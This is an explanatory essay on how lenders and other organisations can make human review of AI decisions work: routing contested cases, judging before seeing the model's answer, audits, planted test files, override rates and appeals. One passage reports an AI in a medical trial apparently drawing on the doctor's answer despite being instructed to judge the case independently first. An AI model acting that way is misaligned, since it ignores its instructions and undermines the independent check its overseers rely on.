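Here p is the predicted probability of an outcome, such as failure to repay. Entropy peaks at 1 when p is 50%. If a lender sends every case with an entropy above 0.9 to a human reviewer, it will refer applicants whose risk is between about 32% and 68%. The woman's 15% risk has an entropy of 0.61 and is above the lender's 10% cut-off, so the lender would refuse her without review. Referring everyone close to the cut-off would select different applicants, but closeness to the cut-off doesn't indicate a moral dispute either.

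If a language model has a rigid default of confidently refusing loans to everyone with a recent foreclosure, its confidence will be as high for people who were laid off as for reckless borrowers, so no confidence threshold can separate the two groups.

Language models differ in how readily they hesitate. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), eight of the ten models in the main comparison left at most 0.2% of directly worded dilemmas unanswered, though the dilemmas called for a choice between two options. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models an "uncertain" option. For most models, the most common reason for disagreement with a human annotator was that the person had taken a side and the model had not. The models also hesitated over the same kinds of question as people did. An organisation therefore has to measure how readily its own model hesitates. Too much hesitation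 is also a problem, because it can send reviewers more cases than they have time to read.

### Other ways to choose cases for review

Disagreement between models may reveal some contested cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models classifying texts disagreed with one another much more about texts that also divided people. But if all the models have the same moral default, they will agree on a case that people would dispute.

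Another approach is to look for evidence that no fixed answer is fair. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that a model abstain when the data are strong enough to rule out both "always yes" and "always no" for a group of similar people. If half the applicants with a certain record repay, for example, the model would refer them all for human review. This test doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it still depends on outcomes, so the model would not refer a group whose members nearly all fail to repay after layoffs, even if people disagree about how to treat them.

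The most direct method is to send cases to human review based on a written list of circumstances. A lender could have a person review every refusal in which the file mentions a layoff, serious illness or time spent caring for a relative, whether or not the model is uncertain. This fails when the file omits the circumstance or when nobody thought to list it. To reduce omissions, the lender could ask all applicants whether events beyond their control had affected their credit, and search their original answers instead of the model's summary.

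At German banks, a lot can depend on whether a loan application is routed to a person. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) explains that the banks' systems mostly apply fixed rules and commonly give each application a green, yellow or red signal. Green applications are approved, red ones are refused, and yellow ones go to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff hear about customers' circumstances but have no authority over clear cases. One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave who he had assumed could not get a mortgage. He asked a caseworker, who told him to process the application manually. The parents seem to have benefited because an employee asked, and not every applicant can count on that.

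Routing can itself disadvantage a group. Sargeant and colleagues note that a lender may have less data on groups it has rarely served, so a model's predictions for them may be uncertain more often. If the lender withholds uncertain predictions from its staff, members of those groups wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. They argue that showing officers the prediction with a yellow warning flag is safer under British discrimination law. But an officer may treat the flag as a reason to refuse, and Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova and colleagues in which most overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged.

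Uneven referral can be avoided. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly, and referred the most uncertain 20% of predictions to a teacher. The weakest students had the lowest referral rate, at 16% to 17%. However, the referred predictions were wrong only 1.45 to 1.60 times as often as the others, so most of the errors were in predictions that were not referred.

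### Showing the reviewer more than one answer

A model can also show that several answers are defensible. *Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for a hiring platform that gives each candidate a range of possible ranks. The system repeatedly hides random parts of a candidate's profile, scores what remains and records how the ranking changes. Recruiters see candidates in order of average rank, plus a second list of people whose rank is especially uncertain.

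In tests with 1,000 candidates per job, most candidates' ranges overlapped so much that the system couldn't reliably tell them apart. For one business development job, the usual ranking and the new one had no overlap by the researchers' measure. A recruiter who saw only a strict ranking would not have known this. But the method tests sensitivity to missing information, so it would not reveal a standard that stays the same throughout, such as a penalty for every career break. A focus group of 30 recruiters and other specialists said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews, and that a separate list might make the candidates on it seem doubtful when the doubt is about the model.

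Showing reviewers the assumptions a model has made may not make their reviews more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Asking the reviewer to judge first

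Reviewers who see the model's answer first may anchor on it, adjusting their view too little from that starting point. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) discussed three remedies with eye doctors: judging the case before seeing the AI's assessment, writing a justification, and considering the opposite conclusion.

Requiring reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's need not take much longer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports that 19 veterinary radiologists spent no more time on their task when they had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings. Whether this order improves decisions is less certain. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, who scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference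 that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

The trial used medical cases in which the AI was usually right, so early advice had more chances to help than to mislead. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an earlier experiment. Its results suggest that people can use advice better if they judge the case first, but that this does not necessarily help them recognise when the AI's judgement is better than theirs.

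For moral defaults, the best reason to have reviewers judge a case before seeing the model's answer is that it produces a record. If a loan officer writes "approve, the layoff explains the foreclosure" and changes this to "refuse" after seeing the model's answer, the lender can see that the model changed the decision and ask why.

The record is useful only if the person and the model judge each case independently, but the person can sometimes see the model's answer before deciding. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme could see in their list of cases whether the AI had tagged a scan as normal, and that some used this to choose which software to read it with. The model can also be influenced by the person. Everett and colleagues saw signs that their AI drew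 on the doctor's answer, although they had instructed it to analyse the case independently first. A lender could avoid both problems by storing the model's answer before the loan officer starts and hiding it until the officer has finished.

### An invented example of reviewers' time

Suppose a model refuses 4,000 loan applicants a month, and 200 of these refusals violate the lender's written policy. The lender has 200 hours of reviewer time.

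It could have reviewers spend three minutes on each refusal, which would take all 200 hours. If they caught 20% of the wrong refusals, they would correct 40.

It could instead send 600 contested cases to a 15-minute review, which takes 150 hours. If those cases include 120 of the 200 wrong refusals and reviewers catch 60% of them, they correct 72. The remaining 50 hours are enough to audit a random 200 of the other 3,400 refusals for 15 minutes each. Those 3,400 contain the other 80 wrong refusals, so the sample should include about five, of which reviewers would catch about three.

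The advantage depends on how many wrong refusals the routing finds. The table's figures are based on the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of the wrong refusals in both the contested cases and the audit.

| Wrong refusals among the 600 routed cases | Corrected in review | Expected in the audit sample | Total corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 72 | 5 | 75 |
| 80 | 48 | 7 | 52 |
| 60 | 36 | 8 | 41 |
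| 44 | 26 | 9 | 32 |
| 30 (no better than random) | 18 | 10 | 24 |

At about 60, routing does no better than a quick look at every file. The first row assumes that routed refusals are wrong about 8.5 times as often as the others. If the ratio were only 1.6, the best that *Knowing When to Defer* measured, the routed cases would contain about 44 wrong refusals, and the lender would correct fewer than by looking quickly at every file. A lender that routes by the model's uncertainty could easily get a ratio that low. Routing by a written list of circumstances might do better, but only an audit can show whether it does.

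The catch rates are invented too, and research offers little help in choosing them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. The example also ignores correct refusals that reviewers might wrongly reverse. If reviewers read every file and reversed 1% of the 3,800 correct refusals, they would approve 38 loans that the policy forbids, almost as many as the 40 wrong refusals they would correct.

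The share of cases a model refers to people is weak evidence of whether review works. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that an organisation has to look at what happens to those cases and judge reliability, human effort and cost together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from that work in which two systems within 0.3 percentage points of each other in accuracy needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability. A lender that compared only accuracy would miss a large difference in staff costs.

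### Random audits of refusals

A random audit includes cases that the model didn't flag and the staff saw no reason to check. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people overseeing an AI that graded exams first tried to regrade everything. They then proposed focusing on cases where they expected problems, such as zero or full marks and fails caused by too few points. Those checks are sensible, but they miss errors in ordinary files that nobody suspects.

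One month's audit gives only a rough estimate. If the lender finds five wrong refusals among 200, the true number among all 3,400 could plausibly be from about 30 to 195. After a year with the same error rate, it would have audited 2,400 files and found about 56 wrong refusals, which narrows the range to roughly 60 to 100 a month. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every wrong refusal, so an audit needs more careful reviewers than routine work does.

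A lender can improve its estimate of wrong refusals by sampling some kinds of case more heavily. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of clinical AI, divides cases into groups and samples each at a known rate. It also hides from the assessors which system and experimental condition they are judging, and has senior staff recheck a random 10% of certain items. For example, a lender might audit one in four of 400 refusals that involve a foreclosure and one in 30 of the other 3,000. If it found ten wrong refusals in the first sample and one in the second, it would estimate about 40 in the first group and about 30 in the second, though the second estimate would be fragile because it is based on one file.

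Combining error reports from different products can reveal a common cause. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses one model for three kinds of summary. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each kind, but only the combined reports show that information goes missing when the input is too long. Similarly, a lender that audited its mortgage, car loan and credit card summaries together might discover that its model leaves out the reasons for missed payments.

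### Planted test cases

An organisation can measure how often a particular reviewer catches wrong refusals by planting test cases with known answers among the real ones. An audit finds wrong refusals but doesn't measure how often that reviewer would catch them.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing AI judgment in science that lenders can adapt. Senior staff first establish the correct decision on a file independently and keep a verified copy. They then change one thing, for example by attaching a refusal to a file that qualifies for the layoff exception. Some reviewers receive the file as routine work, while others are told to look for breaches of policy. If only the second group finds the fault, reviewers can spot it but don't look for it in routine work.

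The lender should also plant a similar file in which refusal is correct, such as one where the foreclosure came before the layoff. Otherwise, a reviewer who approves every applicant who reports a hardship would get a perfect score.

Reviewers can work carefully and still miss an error if they test for the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that wrote software, and the researchers planted a defect that made a program ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. Some participants instead checked for plausible but unrelated risks, and some produced evidence of the defect but still failed to correct it. A loan officer who carefully recalculates an applicant's debts could likewise miss the layoff.

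A reviewer's score is imprecise unless it is based on many cases. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted faults has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, and the lender must make sure that a planted refusal never reaches a real applicant.

Planted cases work best for testing whether reviewers catch errors and departures from a written policy. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness has no agreed correct answer to test against. If the policy doesn't mention layoffs, testers can't fairly mark a reviewer down for approving or refusing, but they can check whether the reviewer noticed the gap and referred it to someone with authority to settle it.

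Langer and colleagues compare such tests with checklists, which might cover whether reviewers are trained and have a button to stop the system. A procedure can pass a checklist and still not work, but tests take more resources and their results may not hold in other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest using tests where a checklist leaves doubt. For reviewers of loan or job applications, a checklist leaves doubt about the most important question, which is whether the reviewers would notice a wrong refusal.

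### What an override rate can and cannot show

A low override rate doesn't by itself show whether reviewers are catching the model's mistakes. Suppose the model refuses 4,000 applicants and reviewers override 40 of those refusals, or 1%. The reviewers may have caught every wrong refusal, or the model may have made 200 and they caught only a fifth. They may also have overridden those 40 refusals simply because they liked the applicants.

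A high override rate doesn't prove that review is working either, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading the rate alongside the reasons for overrides, the time spent and a close review of individual cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, since a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing it. Under this test, a 1% override rate would be alarming if an audit found that 5% of refusals were wrong.

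Agreement can also be a coincidence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) separates judges who follow a recommendation from judges who would have made the same decision anyway. In a simple version of its model:

agreement = a + (1 − a) × J

Here a is the share of cases in which the reviewer would have agreed without seeing the advice, and J is the share of the remaining cases in which the reviewer adopts the advice anyway. If a is 90% and agreement is 95%, then J is 50%. The reviewer then rejects the advice in only 5% of all cases, but that is half of the cases in which their own judgment differed from it.

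The lender needs *a* to calculate *J*. *From Text to Trust* (2025) estimated the equivalent of *a* from people who never saw the AI's advice, and a lender could estimate it from the decisions its officers record before seeing the model's answer. *J* doesn't show whether an officer was wrong to defer to the model, so the lender also has to check the disputed cases against its policy.

The override rate also depends on how easy it is to disagree with the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If approving the model's refusal takes one click and overriding it requires a written report, the override rate will partly reflect that difference in effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career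 where managers reward speed, and that training should include cases in which the model is known to be wrong.

### Appeal to someone new

An appeal lets an applicant supply information that is missing from the file. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends checking that a different person actually re-examines the case. It warns against judging the process by the number of appeals, because people may not know they can appeal or may fear the consequences. Better measures include how long appeals take, how many succeed and whether the same fault recurs.

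A new reviewer may still hesitate to contradict a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading of a mammogram was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that reading came from an AI rather than a person. The lender could therefore hide both the model's recommendation and the first officer's decision until the new reviewer has reached a view.

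### Changing the policy, changing the model or not automating

Case-by-case review treats each wrong refusal separately, even if many have the same cause. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system. Suppose the lender's records show that 100 of the 200 wrong refusals involve documented layoffs, and that a clearer instruction would prevent 80 of them. That change would help more applicants than the reviewers do in the best row of the table, including people whose files nobody would have opened.

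When reviewers keep asking for exceptions even though the model follows the policy, the lender should reconsider the policy. The reviewers' written reasons are the evidence for doing so, which is another argument for recording them. Changing the policy is the best remedy for a recurring problem, provided that the lender tests the new version. But it can't help with unforeseen circumstances, so some individual review remains necessary.

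Using different models is a weaker remedy. It could stop one default from deciding every case, but the models may have similar defaults. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether arguments would change people's minds. The models agreed with people only slightly more than expected by chance, but agreed considerably more with one another. In Chandak's medical dilemmas, however, models differed about as much as physicians did, so the benefit depends on the question. Even where models differ, assigning each applicant to one of them would make the answer depend on luck.

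A second model is more useful for finding cases that a person should decide, though this takes time. The study of second readers cites a Swedish screening trial in which an AI replaced one of two radiologists. The AI and the remaining radiologist detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, with half as many independent human readings, but their disagreements sent 38% more cases to arbitration.

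The remaining option is to leave the decision to people. Zhang and Coston cite the view that developers bear the burden of justifying systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them. Gaube and colleagues leave open what an organisation should do where effective oversight isn't achievable. The case for human decisions is strongest where nobody can state the policy clearly enough to test a model against it, and where a wrong decision, such as a mistaken prison sentence, does serious harm that can't be undone.

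For loans, a middle course is to let the model approve applicants but never refuse them. If officers spent 15 minutes on each of the 4,000 applicants the model would have refused, the work would take 1,000 hours a month. At the same 60% catch rate, they would correct 120 wrong refusals, compared with 75 for the best mix of routing and audits. The lender would pay for 800 more hours of review to correct 45 more refusals. Officers would still know that the model had declined to approve everyone they saw. They would also need a policy on layoffs, or each would decide separately how long the woman's foreclosure should count against her.
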